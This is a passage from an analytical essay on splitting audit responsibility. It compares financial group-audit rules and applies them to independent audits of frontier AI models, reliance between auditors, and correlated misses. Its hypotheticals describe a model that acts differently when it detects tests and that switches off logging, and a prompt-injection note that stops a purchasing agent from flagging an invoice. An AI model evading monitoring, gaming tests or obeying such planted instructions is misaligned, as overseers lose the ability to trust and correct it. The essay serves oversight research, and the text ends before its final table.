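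The firms have to split the work in a balanced way. They consider the expected hours and their teams' experience, and they regularly exchange parts of the work. H3C presumes that a split of up to 60/40 in hours and fees is balanced and that one beyond 70/30 is not. Denmark's experience suggests why a limit is necessary. Danish law required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 to 2005 but didn't regulate how the firms shared the work, and in more than half of the audits in one survey, a single firm took over 80% of the fees. A firm that earns less than 20% of the fees can hardly review its partner's work critically.

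In a cross-review after the tests, each firm checks whether the other carried out the agreed tests, gathered enough evidence and drew sensible conclusions. It then decides whether more tests are necessary, and the two firms agree on what to add. At the end, each firm also checks the accounts as a whole for consistency. Both firms sign the report and must state in it any disagreement between them. A firm that signs without recording a disagreement shares responsibility for the whole opinion, including the parts the other firm tested.

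Cross-review is much cheaper than a second audit but gives less protection. H3C stresses that the firms don't do the work twice, and cites estimates that a joint audit costs 10% to 30% more than an ordinary one. Assume again that a careful auditor finds a hazard with probability 0.6, and that a colleague who reads the auditor's file would catch a quarter of the hazards the auditor missed. Together they find the hazard with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, compared with 0.84 for two independent full searches. The quarter is only an illustration, but a reviewer is limited by what is in the file. Reviewers can see that a test was badly designed or that a conclusion doesn't follow, but they will rarely discover a fact that nobody collected.

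The French rule provides more redundancy in planning, because each firm forms its own view of the risks before they divide the work. If one firm overlooks a hazard, another may still include it in the plan. Whether all this improves audits in practice is disputed.

### One auditor who answers for the group

Most audits of corporate groups have a single lead. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) for such audits. In this standard, the lead is the group auditor and the other firms are component auditors. A component can be a subsidiary, a branch or a function that several subsidiaries share.

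The group auditor plans the audit. It decides which components need work and how far to involve other firms, asks each firm to confirm that it will cooperate, and checks that the firm has the competence and time to do its part. If the partner in charge has serious concerns about a firm, the group auditor must get the evidence without involving that firm.

The group auditor also has to allow for small errors that add up. Suppose errors above €10 million matter in a group's accounts and ten component auditors each ignore anything smaller. Ten errors of €2 million in the same direction would then total €20 million unnoticed. The group auditor therefore sets a lower threshold for each component and asks the component auditors to report all but trivial errors.

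Component auditors report whether they did the work, what errors they found, and any signs of fraud or management bias. The group auditor discusses the important points with them and decides whether it needs to read more of their working papers. If their work is inadequate, it decides what further tests to run and who will run them. It must also check that the group's accounts include every subsidiary they should, because a component auditor who looks at only one subsidiary would be unlikely to notice that another was missing.

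Only the group auditor signs the opinion on the group. It must not mention component auditors in its report unless the law requires it to, and then it must add that the mention doesn't reduce its responsibility.

Such a wide responsibility would be unreasonable without wide access. The IAASB standard requires the company's management to acknowledge its duty to provide all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to staff. If management's restrictions would leave the auditor with too little evidence to give any opinion, the auditor must turn down the job or withdraw from it. Where the law forbids that, the auditor does what work it can and then disclaims an opinion, meaning it states that it cannot give one.

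### Divided responsibility in the United States

American lead auditors normally supervise the other firms too, but there is an exception. PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a standard of the US regulator for listed companies' auditors, lets a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, which then answers for its own part. The lead may do this only under certain conditions:

- The other firm states that it carried out its audit and issued its report under PCAOB standards.
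- The lead determines that the firm knows those standards, the accounting rules and the financial reporting requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- The firm is registered with PCAOB if it played a substantial role in the audit, or if the business it audited is itself an issuer of securities, a broker or a dealer.
- If that business keeps its accounts under different rules, one of the two firms has audited the conversion, and the lead's report makes clear which.

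The lead must also tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility, and get written confirmation that that firm is independent and licensed. The two firms must together test how the separate accounts fit into the company's accounts, including transactions between its businesses.

In its report, the lead names the other firm and gives the size of the part that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenues. The lead relies solely on the other firm's report for its opinion on that part. If the other firm gave anything less than a clean opinion, the lead should mention that, unless the matter is clearly trivial. A lead that cannot divide responsibility has to audit the part itself, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw.

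The exception is meant for unusual cases, such as when a company acquires a business late in the year. According to NFRA's *Proposed Revision in SA 600 for Public Comments* (2024), a consultation paper by India's audit regulator, American rules also ordinarily bar a firm from serving as lead if the firms with divided responsibility together audit more than half of the company's assets or revenues.

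### What happens when one firm does too little

The three rules would require different responses in the earlier example, where Alpha, Beta and Gamma each promise 100 hours and Gamma stops after 40. In a French joint audit, Alpha and Beta would have to review Gamma's file and decide whether the missing tests mattered. If Alpha were the lead under the international standard, it would have to decide who should do the missing tests. Under the American exception, Gamma could no longer honestly state that it had done its audit to the required standard, so Alpha would have to audit Gamma's part, qualify or disclaim its opinion, or withdraw. But Alpha might never find out that Gamma had stopped early, because it relies on Gamma's statements and doesn't have to review Gamma's work.

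| Rule | Testing | Checking the other firms | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French joint audit | Fair share for each firm | Full duty for each firm | Full duty for each firm |
| International lead auditor | Each firm does the part the lead assigns | Full duty for the lead | Full duty for the lead |
| US divided responsibility | Fair share for each firm | The lead checks the firm's standing and how the accounts fit together | Each firm answers for its own part |

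None of these rules lets Alpha give a clean opinion on the whole merely because it did its own 100 hours. This result resembles Singer's position more than Murphy's or Miller's, but for a different reason. Alpha has to deal with the gap because it wants to sign an opinion that covers the gap, and it can avoid the extra work by qualifying the opinion or refusing to sign. The rules protect readers from clean opinions that lack enough evidence, but they don't guarantee that anyone will finish the search.

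An auditor who gives no opinion on the whole therefore has no duty of this kind. Most auditors of AI models are currently in this position, since they report only on their own scopes.

### India's dispute over relying on other auditors

India's standard, SA 600, dates from 2002 and requires much less of lead auditors, which it calls principal auditors. A principal auditor is not responsible for work it entrusts to another auditor unless something should have made it suspicious. It doesn't have to assess the other auditor's competence if that auditor is a member of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), the profession's national body. ICAI's code of ethics also gives it no right to see the other firm's working papers, so it has fewer chances to notice anything suspicious.

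The National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) blames this arrangement for failures in several large audits. The infrastructure group IL&FS had about 250 subsidiaries, associates and joint ventures when it collapsed with debts of ₹90,000 crore (a crore is ten million). Its group accounts had included unaudited figures for some of these entities, and the principal auditor told NFRA that it was "not in our realm" to insist on audits of them all. At the housing lender DHFL, where directors allegedly siphoned off ₹34,000 crore, the principal auditor failed to notice that the group accounts left out a subsidiary. DHFL's branch auditors did poor work too, and NFRA disciplined about 30 of them.

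At Coffee Day, other firms audited a substantial part of the group, and the principal auditors didn't properly consider whether they audited enough of it themselves to act as principal. Reliance Capital had two joint auditors, one of whom reported a suspected fraud of about ₹12,571 crore and resigned. According to NFRA, the other stayed on and didn't adequately investigate that warning.

NFRA has given two slightly different accounts of what went wrong. In the consultation paper, it argued that the exceptions in SA 600 left principal auditors too much discretion. A few weeks later, in *Responsibilities of Principal Auditor and Other Auditors in Group Audits* (2024), it told auditors that they had misread the standard, which already required them to get enough evidence that the other firms' work was adequate. One principal auditor had identified a group's exposure to its controlling owner's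 company as an important matter, yet claimed to have seen no "special circumstances" that called for a closer look at the subsidiaries. That is a poor reading of the rule, but the rule also needs rewriting because auditors can misread it in their own favour.

NFRA proposed a standard close to the international one, under which the principal auditor would answer for the whole opinion and evaluate the other firms' work. It would apply to listed companies and other public-interest businesses, but not state-owned ones. ICAI objects that a principal auditor can't and shouldn't control a colleague who is independently qualified and professionally accountable, according to Business Standard's *MCA considers global audit norms placing responsibility on group auditors*. This is close to Miller's view that responsibility stays with whoever failed to do the work. But investors in the group rely on the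 principal auditor's opinion, and disciplining a branch auditor afterwards doesn't improve that opinion.

ICAI also fears that the change would concentrate work in a few big firms, as Business Standard's *ICAI in talks with NFRA to streamline overlapping audit investigations* reports. A principal auditor that must answer for a subsidiary's audit may prefer to have its own network do it. NFRA replies that the revision would affect at most about 2% of India's active companies. But those companies include the largest listed groups, which presumably pay much more than 2% of all audit fees.

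The dispute is still open. NFRA sent its version of SA 600 to the government in November 2024 and wanted it to take effect on 1 April 2026. In December 2025, ICAI's council approved its own revision, which Rediff's *ICAI Approves SA 600 Revisions for Group Audits* describes as a framework for relying on other auditors and holding both sides accountable. The corporate affairs ministry was still considering the change in July 2026 and doesn't appear to have decided since. NFRA has begun investigating the gold refiner Rajesh Exports, whose auditors allegedly failed to verify the revenues of its foreign subsidiaries. Business Standard reports that ICAI also opposes a separate proposal to make joint auditors jointly and severally responsible.

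### A lead auditor for AI

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a lead auditor for AI, months before the first embedded assessments. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

They expect few organisations to have all the expertise an audit needs, from testing models to computer security and biological weapons. A lead auditor would hire specialists as subcontractors and "assume responsibility for the whole audit", including its scope, conclusions and report. It would also combine evidence that arrives at different times, such as from a yearly review of a company's safety culture and from continuous monitoring of its models. If the developer hires security testers separately, the lead auditor should still see their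 findings and check for gaps between ordinary security risks, such as theft, and those specific to AI, such as tampering with training data.

A lead auditor takes responsibility at the upper three of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, one organisation or a small team examines a system, typically for a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and very roughly estimate its cost at $1 million or more per audit. At the third level, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The highest level requires several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies as well as a lead, so having a lead does not replace redundancy.

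A lead auditor could also put its name on an audit that a subcontractor carried out entirely. Brundage and colleagues suggest making leads sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. An American-style limit on how much work a lead can hand over would be more direct, because a signature may make a lead more careful but can't make it competent to judge a specialist's work. Without that competence, the lead would rely on specialists much as India's principal auditors relied on other firms.

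The limit would be hard to apply to AI. A company's assets and revenues give a rough measure of how much each firm has audited, but nobody has a similar measure for an AI model. A group auditor can also compare the accounts with a list of subsidiaries, but the lead auditor of an AI model would have no list of hazards to check. The lead could at least ask for a list of training runs and internal uses. To test whether such a list is complete, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. They consider this technically difficult and most relevant at the higher levels of assurance.

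The specialists could instead form a consortium of equal partners. They would then need a rule about who answers for gaps, and the French rule would be a good start. But if every partner reviews every other, two partners do two reviews and four do twelve, whereas a lead auditor reviewing three specialists does only three.

### Four assessors without a lead

Suppose a developer signs separate contracts with four assessors, much as OpenAI did, and none of them may show the others confidential evidence. Alpha examines a training run, Beta reviews the developer's own tests, Gamma studies how staff use the model inside the company, and Delta analyses the model's internal workings.

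Alpha finds nothing wrong, but the developer then trains the model further in a second run that no assessor examines. Beta judges the tests to be well designed. Delta notices that the model processes a task differently when the task appears to be a test, which could be harmless. Gamma finds that the model twice switched off a logging tool, and the engineers blame a bug both times. Delta and Gamma each mention their observation briefly. All four reports are reassuring, even though a model that both recognises tests and escapes logging could be dangerous.

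The developer planned this audit one contract at a time. Each assessor tested its own part and signed its own report. None checked the others' work or is responsible for the second run. The arrangement resembles an American audit with divided responsibility, except that no lead auditor combines the parts.

A lead with the powers of a group auditor would have a good chance of catching the problem. It would collect signs too weak to publish, just as a group auditor collects errors too small to matter on their own, and could ask Delta and Gamma to compare their evidence. It would also look for training runs outside every scope. If it found the second run, it could send Alpha to examine that run or refuse to give a clean conclusion. But a mistake by the lead can affect every auditor at once. If the lead accepted the engineers' explanation too readily, it might never connect the two observations.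 A lead would also not help if the developer's records left out the logging incidents.

Naming Alpha as lead without changing the existing contracts would make things worse. Alpha would be responsible for evidence it couldn't see, like an Indian principal auditor without access to working papers, and readers might trust the audit more than they should. A lead would need to be able to see the other assessors' evidence, influence their scopes before they start, order or do additional work, and publicly withhold a conclusion. The subcontracting model would make this easier, because the specialists would work for the lead. Developers may resist it, partly out of a legitimate concern that one outside organisation would hold many of their secrets. They would also lose the power to negotiate each scope separately.

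A more modest version could borrow from the American report. One assessor, or an outside body, could publish a statement that names all four assessors, describes what each examined and what the developer refused them, and lists what nobody examined. Whoever published it would be responsible for the accuracy of that list but not for the others' findings. The statement would have exposed the second training run if the developer had disclosed it. It wouldn't have connected Delta's observation with Gamma's, because its writer would have seen the four scopes but not the evidence.

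## When one AI auditor may rely on another's finding

An auditor with a limited scope often needs a finding that falls within another auditor's scope. If Apollo adopts Transluce's verdict on OpenAI's tests for deception, it saves work and may get a better answer than it could have reached alone. But part of Apollo's conclusion then rests on a check that Apollo didn't do. Apollo needs to know enough about that check to judge whether it suits the purpose, and its readers need to know that only one auditor checked the tests.

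### Two reports, one search

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a particular hazard. An auditor who searches for the hazard has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there, and never raises a false alarm. If one such auditor, Alpha, checks 1,000 of these models, on average 200 contain the hazard and Alpha finds it in 120. Alpha gives the other 880 a clean report, although 80 of them contain the hazard. One clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model contains the hazard from 20% to 80/880, or 9.1%.

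If Beta searches the 880 models independently, it finds the hazard in 48 of the 80 that contain it and clears the other 832. Only 32 of those contain the hazard, so two independent clean reports lower the chance that a model contains it to 3.8%. If Beta instead issues a clean report because it finds Alpha's report convincing, it clears all 880 models and the chance stays at 9.1%. A reader who assumed that both had searched would underestimate the chance by more than half.

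The odds of a hazard start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each independent clean report multiplies them by 0.4, the chance that an auditor misses an existing hazard, so they fall to 0.10 after one report and 0.04 after two. A report that adds no search leaves them unchanged.

Many second reports fall in between. If Beta reviews Alpha's file, as French joint auditors review each other's, and catches a quarter of the hazards Alpha missed, the chance falls to 7.0%. If both auditors search but use the same tools, the chance may also be higher than 3.8%.

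Readers therefore need to know what the second auditor did. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says that an outside assessment may contribute confidence in a developer's claim, an independent method, and expertise. An auditor who rereads the developer's results may catch a bad inference, but only new tests or data can reveal a hazard that those results don't show.

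One auditor's successive reports can overlap too. METR (2026) drew on its measurement of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. The time horizon is roughly how long a task the model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. METR disclosed that it had not made the measurement for that review. Readers shouldn't count the same measurement as new evidence if it also supports a later review.

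### What Beta has to find out about Alpha's work

Beta should first find out which checkpoint Alpha tested and when. A product name isn't enough, because a developer may change the model behind it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose the developer trains the model further after Alpha's clean report, and this has a 5% chance of introducing the hazard. The chance that the model contains the hazard then rises from 9.1% to 13.6%, though Alpha did nothing wrong.

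METR put the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Dates matter just as much when an auditor reviews a document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers models as of 15 July, and METR published its reviews of two sections in October and November. An auditor examining a model that Anthropic trained in the autumn can learn from METR's criticism of the company's methods, but can't apply METR's conclusion about the earlier models to the new one.

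Beta also has to know what Alpha could see. If the developer chose the transcripts, a clean report on them is weak evidence about the rest. In the October review, for example, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. An auditor could easily mistake their review for an independent search of the models, when relying on it would mean relying on Anthropic's evidence and METR's judgement of that evidence.

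A finding that a model can't do something also depends on elicitation, the effort an auditor makes to draw out what the model can do. A model may fail at a task until somebody gives it better instructions, suitable tools or more attempts. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will reveal the ability about 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts will reveal it more than 99% of the time. Beta therefore needs to know how many attempts Alpha made, and with what tools and computing budget, before relying on such a finding. Beta should also ask whether Alpha tested a version that refuses dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker may recover by getting around the safeguards.

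The purpose of the test also matters. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, advises evaluators to state which risks they are testing for and in what context of use. A test may represent a typical user or a malicious one. If Alpha found that ordinary users rarely get dangerous instructions from a model, Beta can't use that finding to show that a determined attacker wouldn't get them.

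### What silence means

If Alpha's report doesn't mention a risk, Alpha may never have tested for it, but Beta might assume that Alpha did and found nothing.

Anthropic made a small mistake of this kind in its February 2026 risk report. It had surveyed people about their use of its models to help judge whether the models could automate research, and its summary of the results counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR (2026) noticed this and called it a significant issue. A single answer counts for more in a small sample, and the survey's small sample was one reason METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

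In the earlier example, the chance of a hazard stays at 20% if Alpha never tested for it. If Beta thinks it equally likely that Alpha tested and found nothing or didn't test, Alpha's silence lowers the chance only to 14.5%, halfway between 9.1% and 20%. Beta can ask Alpha whether it tested, and if Alpha says it did, the chance falls to 9.1% without Beta running any tests.

Silence is even harder to interpret when an auditor can't publish freely. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Until a review appears, outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio is still working, has found no problems or is waiting for permission. Another auditor of the same models therefore shouldn't treat the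 chapter as cleared.

Auditors could prevent most of this confusion by listing every risk a reader might expect them to cover and marking each as tested with nothing found, tested without a clear result, not tested, or tested with a result they are not allowed to disclose. The list would take perhaps an hour to write.

### Evidence that only one auditor has seen

Redactions create a harder problem, because even a careful reader can't recover what is missing. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

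They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring to be stronger. The review's redaction statement wouldn't have corrected this impression, because Anthropic had redacted nothing from the review itself.

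Another auditor can reasonably act on METR's warning about the monitoring even if it can't check that judgement, since a mistaken warning leads to some unnecessary work. But a mistaken clean report may leave a hazard that nobody looks for again. The conditions for relying on another auditor should therefore be stricter when the finding is reassuring.

METR's next assessment at Anthropic, published in November, shows how a company's public and private wording can differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions of the risk report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated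 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

The difference affected METR's conclusion. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

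That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from another auditor bound by confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors publish redacted reports while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. Developers could add other auditors to that list, at least for findings those auditors intend to rely on.

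According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. So another competent auditor might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so a second auditor would at least know what to ask for.

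Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also helps outsiders tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal, because METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts. An auditor who wanted to rely on that investigation would have good reason to ask for the prompts, since AI agents did much of the analysis.

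The same distinction between honesty and judgement would suit auditors who rely on each other. Beta can take Alpha's word that it ran 200 tests and that the model failed them all, but Beta should judge for itself whether those tests are enough to rule out the hazard.

### How doctors may trust one another

Courts in several countries, including Germany, Austria and Italy, use the trust principle to decide how far people who divide dangerous work may count on each other. German lawyers first developed the principle for road traffic. A driver with the right of way may assume that other drivers will give way, unless there are signs that one of them won't. Without this assumption, drivers would have to stop at every side street even when they had the right of way.

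The courts later applied the principle to doctors. A surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is monitoring the patient's breathing properly, and the anaesthetist may assume that the surgeon has planned the operation properly, until there is a concrete reason for doubt. If each had to supervise the other, both would have less attention for their own work, and the patient would lose much of the benefit of having two specialists. A senior doctor may rely less on a trainee, whom the senior must instruct and supervise.

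Italian courts also expect doctors to act on a colleague's mistake if it is obvious and an ordinary doctor could recognise it without the colleague's specialist training. By this standard, a biologist auditing a model wouldn't have to spot a subtle flaw in another auditor's analysis of the model's internal workings, but would have to act if somebody had counted a missing answer as a "no", because any auditor could see that mistake.

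In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set another limit on reliance. During an operation to correct a squint, the anaesthetist supplied oxygen near the patient's face while the eye surgeon used a hot instrument to stop the bleeding. A fire broke out and burned the patient. Each method was acceptable alone but dangerous in combination with the other. The court held that the doctors couldn't simply trust each other in this situation and had to coordinate.

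Auditors face the same difficulty when two observations seem harmless separately but alarming together, as Delta's and Gamma's did in the earlier example of four assessors. Each could trust that the other had observed carefully and still miss the danger unless they compared findings.

The trust principle also depends on conditions that hospitals mostly meet and AI auditors often don't. Surgeons and anaesthetists have recognised qualifications, settled tasks, a shared patient record and the chance to talk during the operation. AI auditors have no comparable licensing system, and confidentiality terms may keep them from talking. Letting them start from the same presumption of trust would be unwise. Alpha should first have to disclose which checkpoint it tested, what access it had, what methods it used and what it left out. Beta could then presume that Alpha did the work it describes.

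### What counts as a reason for doubt

Beta's reason for doubting a finding by Alpha has to concern that finding or Alpha in particular. The mere possibility of a mistake isn't enough, since even a careful auditor in the example misses four hazards in ten. If that were enough, Beta would have to repeat everything. A preference for another method isn't enough either.

The clearest reason not to rely on another auditor's finding is evidence that conflicts with it. If Alpha reports that a model never evades monitoring and Beta finds a transcript in which the model seems to do so, Beta cannot rely on Alpha's conclusion until it learns why the two conflict. Other reasons are a change to the model and Alpha's admission that the developer refused it something it needed.

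Beta should also be wary if Alpha depends on the developer for money. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial ties make it harder to accept a doubtful judgement on trust, though they don't prove a finding wrong.

A less obvious reason is that Alpha may have agreed with the developer for reasons other than those the developer gave. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor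 who cited METR's agreement as support for Anthropic's argument would have misunderstood the review.

When Beta has a doubt, it should first ask Alpha about it and try to see the evidence. It could also repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose 10% of Alpha's 200 results are wrong. If Beta repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one wrong result, and with twenty tests the chance is almost 90%. If only 1% are wrong, repeating ten tests gives Beta about a 10% chance of finding one. A small sample can help detect careless work, but it is likely to miss a rare error, and it can't reveal a test that Alpha should have run and didn't. If the doubt remains, Beta has to do its own search or leave the question open in its report.

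### What Beta may leave out and what it must disclose

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to what it is evaluating, and its transparency about the work. If Alpha met these conditions, Beta would have answers to some of its questions about Alpha. But Alpha could meet them and still have tested an older checkpoint or a different kind of user from the one that concerns Beta.

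If Alpha's finding fits and Beta has no reason to doubt it, Beta may skip the tests that Alpha ran and need not review all of Alpha's raw data. It can spend the time on something nobody has examined, which may well protect the public better than repeating Alpha's tests. Beta still has to compare Alpha's finding with its own evidence and decide what the two mean together.

In its report, Beta should name Alpha and say which conclusions depend on Alpha's work. For example, it could write that it did not test whether the model helps with cyberattacks and relied on Alpha's tests of the 3 November checkpoint. It could add that it read Alpha's full report but not the transcripts, and that it repeated ten of the 200 tests and got the same results. Readers would then know that Alpha had done one full search and Beta a small check of it, and wouldn't lower the estimate to 3.8%.

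Naming the source also lets readers of Beta's report see why its conclusion on cyberattacks has to lapse if Alpha discovers a fault in its tests and withdraws the finding.

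## How likely it is that every auditor misses the same hazard

Beta's clean report may add less than Alpha's did, even if Beta does its own search instead of relying on Alpha's. How much it adds depends on how often Beta finds what Alpha missed. If three auditors each missed 40% of hazards and their misses were independent, 6.4% of hazards would get past all three, as in the first example. If they always missed the same hazards, the figure would be 40%, and the second and third audits would add nothing.

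The error from wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently can grow quickly with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques for making AI systems safe, each of which fails with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* similarly argues that several independent audits make failure less likely, and that methods of reducing risk help more when they are uncorrelated.

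The calculations below assume that one auditor's finding is enough to make the developer act, so a hazard gets through only if every auditor misses it. They also assume that auditors work as hard alongside others as they would alone, which is doubtful.

### Correlation between two auditors

The simplest measure of dependence is the correlation between two auditors' misses, *ρ*. It is 0 if a miss by one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same hazards. If Alpha misses with probability *a* and Beta with probability *b*, the chance that both miss is

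*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

If Alpha and Beta each have a 0.4 probability of missing a hazard, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the probability that both miss it is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. If their misses were independent, it would be 0.16. Once Alpha has missed a hazard, Beta's chance of missing it is 70% instead of 40%. Beta's search is still worth having, because it reduces the share of hazards missed from 40% to 28%.

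The square root is easy to leave out when copying the formula. Without it, the formula gives only a 22% chance that two perfectly correlated auditors both miss a hazard, when by definition the chance is 40%.

The formula works only for pairs. To calculate how often three or more auditors all miss, we have to know why their misses coincide.

### Auditors who miss for the same reason

When several devices fail together, reliability engineers look for the root cause, which is why a device failed, and the coupling factor, which is why the others failed with it (Rausand, *Common Cause Failures*). In one example, two pressure sensors take their readings through the same tap. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor detects high pressure, even if both are working.

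Engineers find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff or procedures. Auditors of an AI model may share a library of tests, an AI system that reads transcripts for them, or the developer's logs. For Apollo and METR, the coupling factor would be their reliance on OpenAI's monitoring records, and the root cause of a miss might be a monitor that failed to record some behaviour.

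The shared component may be so ordinary that nobody thinks of it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same constants, so they could never disagree about what a status code meant, even when both were wrong. The errors were found only because the results "felt thin" and somebody rechecked the data against the catalogue's own definitions. Comparing two auditors' reports wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake either.

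Suppose that, with probability 0.2, something the auditors share hides a hazard from all of them. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability 0.25. A single auditor then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of hazards, as before. But the chance that three auditors all miss the same hazard is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21.25%, more than three times the 6.4% that independence would give. With *n* auditors, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ⁿ, which never falls below 20%.

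This floor also limits what readers can learn from clean reports. If a model has a 20% chance of containing a hazard, three independent clean reports lower that chance to 1.6%. With the common cause, three clean reports lower it only to 5.0%, and further reports from similar auditors could never bring it below 4.8%.

Engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause the beta factor. In this example it is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, so 0.5 would be high for pumps or sensors. He also asks whether the factor stays the same as components improve. For auditors, it may rise. If each auditor works twice as hard, and this squares its independent chance of missing a hazard from 0.25 to 0.0625, a single auditor misses 25% of hazards instead of 40%. But all three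 auditors still miss 20.02% of hazards, only slightly less than the earlier 21.25%, and the beta factor rises to 0.8.

Adding an auditor who doesn't share the common cause works much better. If Delta also misses 40% of hazards, but independently of Alpha, together they miss only 16%, a lower rate than any number of auditors like Alpha could reach.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents that audit other AI agents. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and safeguards. They apply the beta factor to an auditor and the system it audits, because an attack that deceives one may also deceive the other if they share a substrate. For example, a supplier's note might contain a hidden instruction meant to stop a purchasing agent from flagging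 a suspicious invoice. A second agent built on the same family of models might obey the instruction too.

In the main example, a company's internal audit team uses such a second agent to check the purchasing agent. The example assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. Only two of the four types of fault show up in the available logs. The audit catches and reports 5.9% of the faults of those two types that the purchasing agent missed, and none of the other types.

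Ghanem and Al-Bander then compare two ways to improve the audit. An outside firm that uses the same family of models, but has tamper-evident records, catches and reports 8.9% of faults of the worst-covered types. An internal team with similarly secure records and a different substrate catches and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about what that substrate can do. The outside firm is more willing to report faults, but it finds few to report. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind all these figures rather than measuring them, and the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% if the two main assumptions changed. Their comparison still gives a good reason not to judge an auditor's independence only by who employs it.

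### Hazards that are hard for everyone to find

Auditors can miss the same hazards even if they share no tools or evidence, because some hazards are harder to find than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains the same effect in software, in work for NASA. Engineers there hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. But some inputs are harder to program for than others. For example, landing a plane in severe wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air. If one version fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

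Suppose an auditor misses each easy hazard with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.7, and half of all hazards are easy and half are hard. An auditor then misses 40% of hazards on average. Two auditors both miss an easy hazard with probability 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.49, so on average they both miss 25% of hazards. If auditors miss an average share *p* of hazards, the chance that two of them both miss one is *p*² plus the variance of the miss probability across hazards, here 0.16 + 0.09. Their misses are independent only if every hazard is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely for software, and it seems at least as unlikely for AI models, whose hazards range from obvious refusal failures to deliberate concealment.

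The following table gives the chance that every auditor misses a hazard, if a single auditor always misses 40%.

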